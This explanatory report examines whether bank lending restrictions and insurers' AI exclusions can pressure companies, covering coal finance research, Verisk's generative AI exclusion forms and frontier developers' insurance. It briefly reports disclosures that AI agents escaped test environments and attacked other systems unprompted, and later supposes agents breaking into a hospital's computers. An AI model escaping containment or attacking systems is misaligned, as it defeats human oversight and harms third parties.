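The published study's abstract gives the emissions avoided as 0.62 gigatons of carbon dioxide equivalent. The 2024 draft gave one gigaton for 2015 to 2021. To get that figure, the researchers estimated that the banks' policies made the average plant about 20% more likely to close each year, then calculated how many plants would have stayed open without the policies and how much those plants would have emitted.

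The draft figure left out emissions from the power sources that replaced the closed plants. Green and Vallee wrote at the time that halving the figure would be a conservative correction. The new abstract refers to emissions from energy production instead of coal, so they may have made a similar correction. By the draft's estimate of a car's lifetime emissions, 0.62 gigatons is equivalent to about 12 million petrol cars.

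The worldwide estimate is less certain than the comparison between companies. If companies with little exposure ran their plants harder because others had closed, the comparison would overstate the reduction in coal use, since part of that use had only moved. Banks' total lending to coal companies has also barely changed since the study's data ended in 2021. The study is good evidence that dependent borrowers lost some access to money, but weaker evidence that the coal industry as a whole shrank by any particular amount.

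### Mountaintop removal mining

Banks had tried something similar a few years earlier with mountaintop removal, in which companies blast the top off a mountain to reach a thin seam of coal. According to the campaign group BankTrack, Bank of America announced the first policy limiting finance for it in December 2008. Citi and Credit Suisse followed in 2009, and Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo in 2010. BankTrack credited all six with clearly moving away from companies that mainly mined this way.

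*Can Banks Save Mountains?* (Haushalter, Henry and Iliev, 2023) tested that claim with loans from the 80 largest lenders to the coal industry between 2000 and 2020. Because the banks adopted their policies at different times, the paper could compare lending before and after each announcement with lending by banks that had made none. The policies did not significantly reduce how often or how much banks lent to these mining companies, or significantly change the terms. Mountaintop coal production fell by more than 70% between 2008 and 2016, according to government figures that Wells Fargo cited in its policy, but the paper did not find that the banks' policies had caused the fall.

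Large banks, banks under media attention and banks with depositors in the affected states were somewhat more likely to cut their lending. Haushalter and colleagues concluded that many banks had announced policies mainly to improve their environmental ratings.

The wording of the policies made it easy for some mining companies to keep borrowing. Wells Fargo, for example, said that it did not lend to companies "engaged primarily" in mountaintop removal. Under this policy, a large mining company that used the method at a few of its sites could still borrow for general purposes. Scientific American's *Piggy Banks* reported that few banks had withdrawn money after adopting a policy.

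Most banks did not withdraw, so borrowers had little lending to replace. The study is good evidence that banks may not act on a narrow promise, but it provides little evidence about what happens to a company whose banks do withdraw.

### Operation Choke Point

Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department programme, is a better test of whether borrowers can replace their banks. In November 2012 officials proposed threatening banks with subpoenas to discourage them from serving merchants the officials considered high-risk. The department issued 60 subpoenas to banks and payment processors between February and August 2013. To identify high-risk merchants, officials used a list that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had published in 2011 as informal guidance. The list included legal businesses such as gun and ammunition sellers, tobacco shops, payday lenders,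 dating services and pornography sellers.

The officials said they were concerned about fraud, but there is evidence that some also disapproved of the businesses. A 2014 report by congressional staff described a senior FDIC official who wanted the agency's letters to mention pornography whenever they discussed payday lenders. After criticism in Congress and lawsuits, the government ended the programme in 2017.

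*Defunding Controversial Industries* (Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues, 2024) studied the programme's effect on borrowers using confidential Federal Reserve records of every corporate loan above $1 million from banks with at least $50 billion in assets, from mid-2012 to mid-2016. The government had blacked out the names of the banks it pressured, so the researchers identified them mainly from an expert's report in one of the lawsuits. These banks resembled the others in size, profits and how much they lent to the listed industries. This makes the programme close to an experiment that picks at random which banks must withdraw.

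The researchers compared borrowers whose banks had come under pressure with borrowers of similar size, in the same industry and state, that used other banks. The pressured banks cut credit to the listed businesses by about 5%. The cut was nearly 10% for small and medium-sized firms, those with assets below $250 million, while credit to large firms did not change significantly. The chance that a pressured bank would end a relationship with a listed business in a given quarter nearly doubled from the usual 4.8%.

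The businesses then opened new relationships with banks outside the programme 74% more often than usual, and kept more of their existing relationships with those banks. Their total credit, interest rates, profits and investment did not change significantly, but smaller firms had to accept shorter loans and offer more collateral. Total credit did fall modestly for small firms that already had a lot of debt. Large profitable firms ended up with more credit than before, perhaps because they were preparing for further cancellations.

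These borrowers were easy for a new bank to take on because they were not unusually risky. The banks' own estimates put the chance of default at 2.1% for the listed businesses and about 2% for comparable ones. It is also much easier for a company to make up for a 5% or 10% cut in lending than to replace its main lender.

The data leave out the businesses that probably suffered most. Payday lenders were one of the programme's main targets, but few borrowed from large banks, and the researchers excluded financial companies. Many small merchants needed a bank to process card payments more than they needed a loan. The study covers only borrowers, so it cannot show whether those merchants found a replacement.

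Sachdeva and colleagues say in a University of Rochester article that lending restrictions have to be broad and coordinated to have an effect. They also say it is unclear what would have happened if the government had pressed every regulated bank, since foreign banks and other lenders might have stepped in.

### General climate pledges

Many banks have made broad promises to reduce the emissions they finance, without saying which companies they will refuse. Marcin Kacperczyk and José-Luis Peydró studied banks that had committed to the Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' plans for cutting emissions. According to Green and Vallee's summary, the commitments affected which companies could borrow, but part of the effect came from new loans to cleaner companies, and high-emitting companies did not reduce their emissions.

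*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Marques-Ibanez and Verner, 2024) uses official records covering all bank lending in 19 European countries. Banks that made climate commitments received better environmental and social ratings, and they reduced lending to the sectors their commitments had named as priorities. But their lending and loan prices changed no differently from those of other banks, so the commitments probably did not cause the reduction.

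Green and Vallee checked whether such pledges could explain their results. They measured each coal company's exposure to banks that had joined the Science Based Targets initiative and added this exposure to their calculation. It had no detectable effect, and the effect of specific coal policies barely changed. But their estimate for the general pledges is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

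### When does a bank's exit work?

The disagreement is partly about whether the banks withdrew at all. After the mountaintop policies and the general pledges, most banks lent much as they would have otherwise. Their borrowers had little capital to replace, so these cases do not support the claim that capital is easy to replace. They show that a policy has to be firm enough for outsiders to tell whether a bank has broken it. Within the coal study too, banks with stricter policies cut their lending more.

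The dispute over whether borrowers could replace the lost lending therefore depends on coal and Operation Choke Point. Banks cut lending in both cases, but the borrowers fared differently. Banks with coal policies had supplied 60% of the coal industry's debt. Many of those policies were partial, so the share of lending withdrawn was smaller, but a coal company looking for a new lender still found that most of the obvious ones restricted coal lending in some way. Under Operation Choke Point, a tobacco wholesaler whose bank came under pressure from the Justice Department could move to a bank that wasn't under pressure.

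Coal companies also need more long-term money. A coal power plant costs a lot to build and may run for decades, and the industry relies on loans and bonds that banks arrange. Two cases are too few to tell how much this mattered compared with the share of lenders that left. The evidence within each study that a company's need for credit matters is stronger. In one, borrowing fell most at small companies and those most dependent on coal, and in the other, only small, heavily indebted firms lost credit. Large companies mostly kept their access to money in both, so the same pressure may have less effect on companies as large as the leading AI developers.

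| Condition | Exit is more likely to reduce borrowing when | Exit is less likely to reduce borrowing when |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lenders that leave | Most of the industry's usual lenders restrict it, as with coal | Only some banks withdraw, as in Operation Choke Point |
| Firmness of the policy | It names the loans the bank will refuse and sets dates, like Barclays' coal policy | It is narrow or vague, like the mountaintop policies and general climate pledges |
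| Borrower's need for bank debt | The company is small, heavily indebted or dependent on long-term loans | The company is large and profitable, or can raise money in other ways |

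## What are insurers excluding when they exclude AI?

Unlike the insurers that dropped coal mines, insurers worried about AI have mostly kept their clients and added exclusions to their policies. The exclusions matter because many ordinary policies already cover losses caused by AI without mentioning it, which insurers call silent AI cover. If a customer is hurt following dangerous advice from a shop's chatbot, the shop's general liability insurer would probably have to pay, as it would if she slipped on a wet floor.

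Insurers have dealt with silent cover before, when older policies turned out to cover cyberattacks that nobody had priced. They excluded those attacks and sold cyber insurance separately. According to Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide for companies that buy insurance, insurers seem to be doing the same with AI, but faster.

### Verisk's three forms

Most American commercial insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. ISO forms underlie about 82% of American property and casualty policies, according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*. In July 2025 ISO published optional AI exclusions that insurers could start adding to general liability policies in January 2026.

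A general liability policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for what insurers call personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes how each form changes this cover:

- CG 40 47 removes losses arising out of generative AI from both Coverage A and Coverage B.
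- CG 40 48 removes them from Coverage B only.
- CG 35 08 applies to separate cover for harm caused by products a company has sold or work it has finished. It removes bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI.

The forms are short, and the working part of CG 40 48, in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), is a single sentence followed by a definition. All three forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system, trained on data, that can "create content or responses" such as text, images or code. A program that only scores loan applications would probably fall outside this definition, although an insurer could argue that a score is a response.

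Verisk deliberately wrote its exclusion forms to cover generative AI but not older kinds. Joseph Lam, who helped write the forms, said that businesses had used AI for decades but insurers saw unique risks in generative AI (Gale 2025, *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*).

### Berkley, AIG and Great American

W.R. Berkley, a large American commercial insurer, wrote its own clause and labelled it "absolute". It is for use in directors and officers insurance, errors and omissions insurance (which covers mistakes in professional work) and insurance for people who manage employee benefit plans. According to Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, the clause excludes, among other things, claims over a company's use or development of AI, its statements about AI, and alleged breaches of AI laws. It also excludes the cost of responding to a regulator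 who demands that the company monitor its AI risks.

Berkley's definition of AI is much wider than Verisk's. It includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Berkley adapted it from a definition that the OECD, a group of 38 countries, wrote for use in legislation. Gale points out that an ordinary statistical model might qualify. Other insurers' definitions are muddled, such as Frederick Mutual's, which defines AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence".

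Exclusions also differ in whose use of AI triggers them. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* notes that Berkley's clause applies to use by "any person or entity". Hamilton Select, another insurer, excludes only use by the insured. The difference could matter in a case like that of the British engineering firm Arup, whose employees transferred £20 million to fraudsters after a video call with AI-generated copies of their colleagues. If shareholders sued the directors of a company over a similar loss, and the company had never used AI itself, Berkley's clause could still leave the directors without cover, but Hamilton's would not.

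In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had asked state regulators for permission to exclude claims linked to tools such as chatbots and AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. AIG told the Illinois regulator that such claims would probably increase over time but that it had "no plans to implement" the exclusion, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. A year later, an AIG spokesman said that the company adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a republished Wall Street Journal report. The fact that AIG has an AI exclusion is therefore weak evidence that it intends to use it.

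### One chatbot and three claims

Suppose a chain of hardware stores puts a chatbot on its website, using a model from a frontier AI developer. The chatbot falsely tells one customer that a local roofing firm lost its licence for fraud. The roofer loses contracts, sues the chain and wins $1.5 million. The chatbot tells another customer that two cleaning products are safe to mix. The fumes damage her lungs, and she wins $600,000. The chain's shareholders then sue its directors for putting the chatbot online without testing it.

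Without an AI exclusion, the general liability insurer would probably pay the roofer and the customer a total of $2.1 million, if the policy's limits are high enough. With CG 40 48, it would pay $600,000 and the chain would pay the other $1.5 million. With CG 40 47, the chain would pay the full $2.1 million. The shareholders' claim falls under directors and officers insurance, which is subject to Berkley's clause but not to Verisk's forms.

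| Clause in the chain's policies | Roofer (defamation) | Customer (injury) | Shareholders (against directors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI exclusion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| CG 40 48 | Removed | Covered | Covered |
| CG 40 47 | Removed | Removed | Covered |
| CG 35 08 | Covered | Removed from separate products cover, if the chain has it | Covered |
| Berkley's exclusion | Covered | Covered | Removed |

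Claims like the roofer's already exist. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for at least $110 million. It alleges that an AI summary in Google's search results described a nonexistent lawsuit against it by the state's attorney general, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result.

Verisk's forms would not change the coverage for some well-known AI mistakes. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount up to 90 days after his flight, and an adjudicator held the airline responsible. American Banker's *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings* includes the case among the liability risks of generative AI. But the passenger lost money and suffered no injury, property damage or defamation, so a general liability policy would probably not have covered his claim even without an AI exclusion.

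### How much does "arising out of" cover?

The chatbot plainly caused the harm in the hardware example, but many cases will be less clear because the forms exclude losses "arising out of" generative AI without specifying how large a part AI must play. A builder might use AI for one cost estimate and do the rest of the job by hand. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could try to exclude that claim, according to Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* gives the example of a drawing that AI helped to produce and an engineer then checked and approved. If the structure fails, the insurer may still argue that the loss arose out of AI.

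American courts may not agree, because they tend to interpret exclusions narrowly and resolve ambiguity against the insurer that wrote them. An insurer must also usually defend a whole lawsuit if the policy might cover any part of it. If the injured customer in the example also claimed that the store's own labels lacked a warning, the insurer might have to pay for the chain's lawyers despite CG 40 47. Policyholder Pulse adds that courts often refuse to read an exclusion so broadly that it "swallows" the cover the client bought. That argument gets stronger as companies use AI in more of their work.

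These arguments come from lawyers who advise policyholders and have reason to be optimistic. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that there was no leading court case on the AI exclusions as of July 2026. Until there is one, a company with CG 40 47 in its policy can't be sure what coverage it has lost.

### Why do insurers want these clauses?

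The most serious worry is accumulation risk. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 business clients, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim over its chatbot. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, about 100 clients will claim in a typical year, and the total will rarely exceed $130 million.

Now suppose that all the chatbots run on the same model, and the only danger is a 1% chance each year that a faulty update makes every one of them give the same harmful advice. Each client is as risky as before, and the insurer still expects to lose $100 million a year on average. But it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It would need enough capital to cover that year's claims, and the cost of the capital could push the premium far above what clients would pay. Reinsurance would help less than usual, because reinsurers would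 be exposed to the same faulty update through many insurers at once.

Real clients fall between the two cases, since some chatbot failures come from a single company's careless setup, but many businesses rely on a few models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could bear a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure in a widely used model that produced thousands of claims at once.

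Accumulation doesn't fully explain the wording, though. An insurer could handle accumulation by capping its total payments for AI losses, and some policies set lower limits for particular risks. CG 40 47 also excludes isolated claims over badly configured chatbots, which an insurer could cover like any other accident if it knew how often such claims arose.

Insurers know little about what they are excluding. Lam told American Banker that Verisk had no specific risk scenarios in mind when it wrote the exclusion and wanted to give insurers a choice about a new technology. Insurance Journal cites a Gallagher study that found AI-related lawsuits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025, but the largest categories were patent claims (11.9%) and copyright claims (11.2%), which are little help in estimating how often a chatbot will injure someone.

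It can be hard to tell whether AI caused a loss. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* warns brokers that AI losses will look like fraud, data breaches or professional negligence, and will not be labelled "AI claims". If a patient dies after an AI tool invents a line in the doctor's notes and the doctor doesn't notice, the doctor's insurer might blame the software, and the software company's insurer might blame the doctor. An insurer that expects many such disputes may prefer to exclude AI losses altogether.

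These reasons are all actuarial, unlike many insurers' reasons for leaving coal. Lam also argues that without exclusions some underwriters would turn the client away, so an exclusion may let a business keep the rest of its cover.

### Filed forms and actual policies

Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched state records for generative AI exclusions. Rosanes reports that it found none in mid-2025 and 4,078 by the end of July 2026, 2,369 of them in force. Every state except Minnesota had at least one. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* mistakenly gives the number in force as the number filed.

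Neither number is a count of policies. Insurers in the regulated market generally file their wording with each state before using it, so one company's exclusion can produce dozens of records. Even once a form is in force, the insurer may never attach it to a policy. The count also omits specialist insurers outside the ordinary filing system, some of which began excluding AI early. It is a good measure of how many insurers have prepared to exclude AI, but not of how many businesses have lost cover.

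Some policies contain the clauses. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" the insured's use of generative AI, and Gallagher says that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear. But Lam said in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting Verisk's forms, and Bloomberg Law later described a "limited rollout". George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells AI cover to businesses that lose it elsewhere, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use the forms immediately.

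Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is still silent, which shows that affirmative AI cover, which expressly includes AI losses, is still rare. The estimate doesn't measure how much risk exclusions have removed, because excluded losses aren't part of insured risk. Exclusions could spread rapidly and leave the percentage almost unchanged.

Hindustan Times reports that Verisk is considering further optional exclusion forms, including one for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems without instruction. An agent built on a language model probably already counts as generative AI under Verisk's definition, so a new form might mainly settle disputes about losses from an agent's actions rather than its text.

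### Marsh's objection

Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, arranges cover for companies. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that would increase uncertainty and disputes. Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed an AI exclusion.

On a call reported in Saini's (2026) *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Studer said that much AI risk is an evolution of risks insurers already cover, and that it will be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the other causes of a loss. An accountant who gives bad tax advice has made the same mistake whether or not AI drafted the letter. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* similarly contrasts a ransomware attack, which is a distinct event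 that a policy can exclude, with the output of an AI system, which becomes part of a company's own advice or hiring decisions.

Marsh has a commercial interest in the argument because its clients want broad cover, but the argument is sound on disputes. It is less convincing on accumulation. Insuring ten thousand accountants is a normal risk when each makes their own mistakes but not when they all repeat one model's mistake, even though each client's complaint looks the same. John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, acknowledged on the same call that the industry still needs to understand how AI risks add up, and said that there had been very few claims so far.

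Clients could slow the spread of exclusions by threatening to switch insurers. Coal mines replaced most of the insurers they lost, and replacing AI cover should be easier while most policies don't mention AI, because a rival only has to leave out an optional clause. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may hesitate to exclude AI because it would make their policies less attractive, and may charge extra for the risk instead. Clients would lose this leverage if most insurers added the clause after the same bad event, such as a widespread model failure.

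### How could an exclusion reach an AI developer?

The clauses mainly affect businesses that use AI. Fenwick mentions retailers, manufacturers and banks whose employees use ordinary AI tools to summarise contracts or screen job applicants. Small companies are the most likely to miss a change in their policies, since few employ anyone to read them closely. Frontier AI developers buy their own insurance, so clauses in their customers' policies don't directly affect their coverage.

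AI exclusions could have an indirect effect through contracts. Suppose the hardware chain pays a software company $120,000 a year for its chatbot, and the contract limits the software company's liability to one year's fees. The chain owes $2.1 million but can recover at most $120,000 from the software company. That limit hardly mattered while the chain's insurer was paying, but with CG 40 47 in its policy, the chain must pay the remaining $1.98 million itself.

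When the contract comes up for renewal, the chain has a reason to ask for a higher limit or an indemnity, which is a promise to pay claims on the customer's behalf. It might also demand proof that the software company has insurance for AI errors. The software company didn't build the model and may be too small to pay, so it would ask the developer for the same promise. Bloomberg Law recommends that companies seek indemnities and insurance requirements in their contracts with AI suppliers. In construction, Gallagher warns that project owners usually assume a builder's standard policy covers injuries, so a builder with CG 40 47 could break its contract without realising it. Owners who notice the gap may start asking about AI, and the builder would pass their questions to its software suppliers.

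If a developer gave that promise to thousands of customers, it would take on the accumulation risk that their insurers had refused. In the earlier example, the developer would bear the $10 billion cost of a faulty update instead of the insurer, and so would have a strong reason to test updates more carefully. An exclusion written for shops and builders could therefore discipline a developer that has no dealings with the insurer.

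But at each step the pressure may fail to reach the developer. The chain could move to an insurer without the exclusion, as Marsh recommends. It could buy affirmative cover such as Testudo's, which offered up to $10 million when it was announced and which Testudo says fits Verisk's exclusion. It could also carry the risk uninsured, as small firms often do with risks they don't know about. Even if the chain stopped using the chatbot for safety advice, the developer would lose only a little revenue and face no new liability.

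A developer can also refuse. A hardware chain has little bargaining power against a company with millions of customers, and the software company in between depends on the developer's model. Large hospital groups and banks are better placed to insist, because developers compete for their business and some could switch to another model. For now, the case for this kind of pressure rests on lawyers' and brokers' advice about what customers should ask for. There is little evidence of what developers have agreed to. Exclusions would also have to become much more common before enough customers had a reason to ask.

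## How much insurance do frontier AI developers have, and do they need it?

A developer that promised to pay for its customers' AI losses would have to use its own insurance or its own funds. Developers rarely disclose how much insurance they have. The best-known figure comes from an October 2025 Financial Times report, summarised for Reuters in *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (Dey, 2025). People familiar with OpenAI's policy said the company had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged by Aon. Another person said the figure was much lower, but all agreed that the cover fell far short of what the lawsuits against OpenAI might cost.

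OpenAI has not confirmed the figure, but no better one has replaced it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, still relies on it.

OpenAI had also considered insuring itself by setting aside some of its investors' money, possibly in a captive, an insurer it would own. According to CSIS, Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform liabilities since the 2010s. A captive funded with $1 billion of OpenAI's money could pay $1 billion of claims, but OpenAI could have paid those claims directly. The captive would add to OpenAI's protection only if it bought reinsurance from someone else.

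Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit brought by a group of authors. A person with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that the company was partly using its own funds for such settlements.

In the prospectus for its first public share sale, published in October 2026, Anthropic warned that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic also said that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms "or at all" (National Law Review).

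These passages, like the coal companies' warnings to investors, don't show that Anthropic asked for cover and failed to get it. But insurers and brokers describe the market in much the same way.

### What will insurers sell to a developer?

Frontier AI developers have the usual corporate policies, such as general liability and cyber insurance, according to brokers quoted in Hindustan Times. AI-specific cover is much smaller. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors made by AI models, and CSIS estimates that the most a client can get in the specialist market is between $25 million and $50 million.

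Lewin-Smith of Testudo told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so he benefits if people think it is scarce. Kalinich, whose firm would earn more by arranging larger policies, had said a year earlier that the insurance industry did not have enough capacity for model providers.

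CSIS says a single Fortune 500 company can buy cover worth billions in established lines such as property and marine cargo, so the size of AI developers is not the obstacle to insuring them. The accumulation of claims is a bigger problem, because an insurer could face claims under a single policy from everyone who used the developer's model.

Insurers also have no typical AI loss from which to calculate a premium. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, the deepfake fraud cost Arup about $25 million, and the authors' lawsuit cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, so averaging the three would not help predict the next loss.

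The available AI insurance also has conditions that suit developers badly. According to Bloomberg Law, some policies cover only declared models used for their declared purposes, so a developer that releases several models a year would have to keep updating its list. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the client can't explain, and Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that developers cannot fully control what a model does. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), some insurers exclude AI failures that affect many customers at once, which developers have most reason to fear.

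Ordinary policies may not pay either, even without an AI exclusion. *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, discusses a dispute over whether Meta's general liability insurers had to cover lawsuits about addictive features such as infinite scroll. These policies pay only for injuries caused by an "occurrence", which roughly means an accident, and the court defined the word narrowly. Families are now suing OpenAI over suicides that followed long conversations with ChatGPT. If they blame the way OpenAI designed the chatbot, its insurers could argue that a design decision is not an accident.

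### Why can a large developer manage with so little?

Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30, 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus. The table compares this $131.7 billion total with the cover on offer and with some actual and possible losses. The verdict in the table, mentioned by EconoFact, is from a case in which a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software.

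| Sum | Amount | Share of Anthropic's $131.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's highest limit for AI errors | $50 million | 0.04% |
| Verdict in the Tesla Autopilot case | $240 million | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks | up to $300 million | 0.2% |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 1.1% |
| A hypothetical catastrophic judgment | $100 billion | 76% |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. At that rate, its copyright settlement equaled about eight days of revenue, and Munich Re's largest policy would pay out less than seven hours' worth. Anthropic has enough money to pay about 550 verdicts the size of the one against Tesla.

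In the earlier example, a company paid $1.25 million a year to insure against a 2% chance of losing $50 million, $250,000 more than it would get back on average. A company with $60 million in the bank might pay that to avoid ruin, but Anthropic would be paying it to avoid losing 0.04% of its money. It would do better on average to keep the premium and pay any claim itself.

A $100 billion loss could cause Anthropic serious trouble, and so could a $50 billion judgment, because the company has also agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. That is roughly $45 billion to $64 billion a year, and it can't cancel most of the contracts. Insurers that specialise in AI told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest developers' potential liabilities run into the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers have an interest in a high estimate,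 and most of the lawsuits so far are much smaller.

No insurer sells cover on that scale, so none can threaten to withdraw it. The policies insurers could withdraw are too small to affect the company much.

A developer's owners might not want full cover for a catastrophe. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, so insurance beyond what the company is worth would mostly protect victims. An uninsured developer has a reason to avoid losses it could afford to pay, arguably a stronger one than an insured developer has, because it would bear them alone. But it has much less reason to worry about how far the damage from a disaster would exceed its assets.

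OpenAI had raised about $60 billion by October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, and $300 million is 0.5% of that. But the $60 billion includes money OpenAI has already spent. According to EconoFact, AI companies without profits must use venture funds and insurance to pay for lawsuits. Google and Meta can use the profits from their advertising businesses.

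### Which policies must a developer hold?

A coal mine operator must show a state regulator proof of liability insurance to keep its permit. AI developers must also buy some insurance, but most of it has little to do with their models.

Nearly every American state requires employers to insure their workers against injuries on the job. Insurers that withdrew from coal mostly kept selling this coverage, and they would have even less reason to stop covering office workers. Most states also let large employers insure themselves if they can show they have the money.

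Data centres are a more promising source of pressure. Lenders who finance a building normally require the borrower to insure it, because the building secures the loan. A developer that couldn't insure a data centre under construction might lose the loan and have to stop work. But insurers are competing for this business, which Aon has called "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity". An insurer can refuse to cover a chatbot's mistakes and still insure the data centre against fire, a risk it understands well. To put pressure on developers through this cover, insurers would have to turn down business they want.

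A developer that rents computing may not need to insure the data centres it uses. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's, and the owners of those data centres arrange the insurance for the buildings.

Customers can also require insurance. CSIS says businesses routinely refuse suppliers who can't prove they have the relevant cover. A developer that wants to sell to banks and hospitals therefore probably needs ordinary liability and cyber policies. There is less evidence that customers can make developers insure against harm their models cause. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Anthropic and other model providers offer similar terms. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re says such contracts leave the customer with most of the liability. According to CSIS, even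 large customers routinely accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

Intellectual property is an exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's rights. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that American AI lawsuits are concentrated in intellectual property, so developers have accepted responsibility for the most common kind of claim. The promise doesn't cover deaths, injuries, defamation or cyberattacks, where the twelve-month limit still applies.

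No law in the United States or the European Union appears to require developers of general-purpose models to insure against the harm those models cause. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called on governments to require this insurance. New EU rules on product liability start on December 9, 2026 (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). They impose strict liability, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. The rules may make developers want more insurance, but they don't require developers to buy it. A developer that lost its AI cover could legally keep operating, with its owners bearing the risk.

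Investors could demand cover even if the law doesn't require it. According to Hindustan Times, some insurers sell specialist policies to the major AI companies as a way to reassure investors and regulators, because a policy shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and is willing to bear some of it. A $50 million policy would be worth more to Anthropic for this reassurance than for the payout. But investors don't seem to have needed much reassurance. Bloomberg Law notes that Anthropic's share sale reportedly drew orders for six times as many shares as were available, after the company had told investors that its worst risks might be uninsurable.

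### Could insurers refuse to cover the directors?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump who is now part of a White House task force on AI, has suggested using insurance to put pressure on the people who run the developers. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement with Trump on safety controls. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company agreed to test its own controls, bring in an outside auditor and have an independent committee of its board oversee the auditors' reports. The agreement has no penalties, but Sacks argued in a social-media post that insurance could supply them. An insurer might in some circumstances use a safety problem reported under the agreement as a reason to deny directors and officers (D and O) cover.

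Suppose an auditor tells the board committee in March that the company's AI agents can escape from their test environment, and the directors do nothing. In June some agents break into a hospital's computers. The share price falls, and shareholders sue the directors for ignoring the report.

D and O insurance exists to cover claims of bad management, so the insurer can't refuse to pay merely because the directors behaved badly. It needs a reason in the policy. David Halbreich, a lawyer who helps companies recover money from insurers, discusses one possible reason in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). A company's statements about its governance when it applies for cover can become a warranty, a promise on which the cover depends. If the developer renewed its policy in April and said it knew of no unresolved safety problems, the insurer could argue that the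 March report proves the statement false. If it renewed in January, before the report existed, that argument would fail.

D and O policies usually cover claims made during the policy period, whenever the conduct took place. An insurer that learns of the June break-in could add an exclusion for it at the next renewal. If shareholders sued the directors after the renewal, the directors might have no cover unless the company had already notified the insurer under the old policy.

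A company's wealth does less to protect its directors from personal liability than it does to cover copyright claims. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows a company to reimburse its directors for many legal costs, but generally not for what they owe in a lawsuit brought on the company's own behalf, so directors rely on insurance for that. An outside director with a modest fortune would probably worry about losing this insurance, though a billionaire founder might not. But since 2022 Delaware has allowed companies to provide it through a captive, an insurer that the company itself owns, so a rich developer could replace much of the cover if commercial insurers withdrew it.

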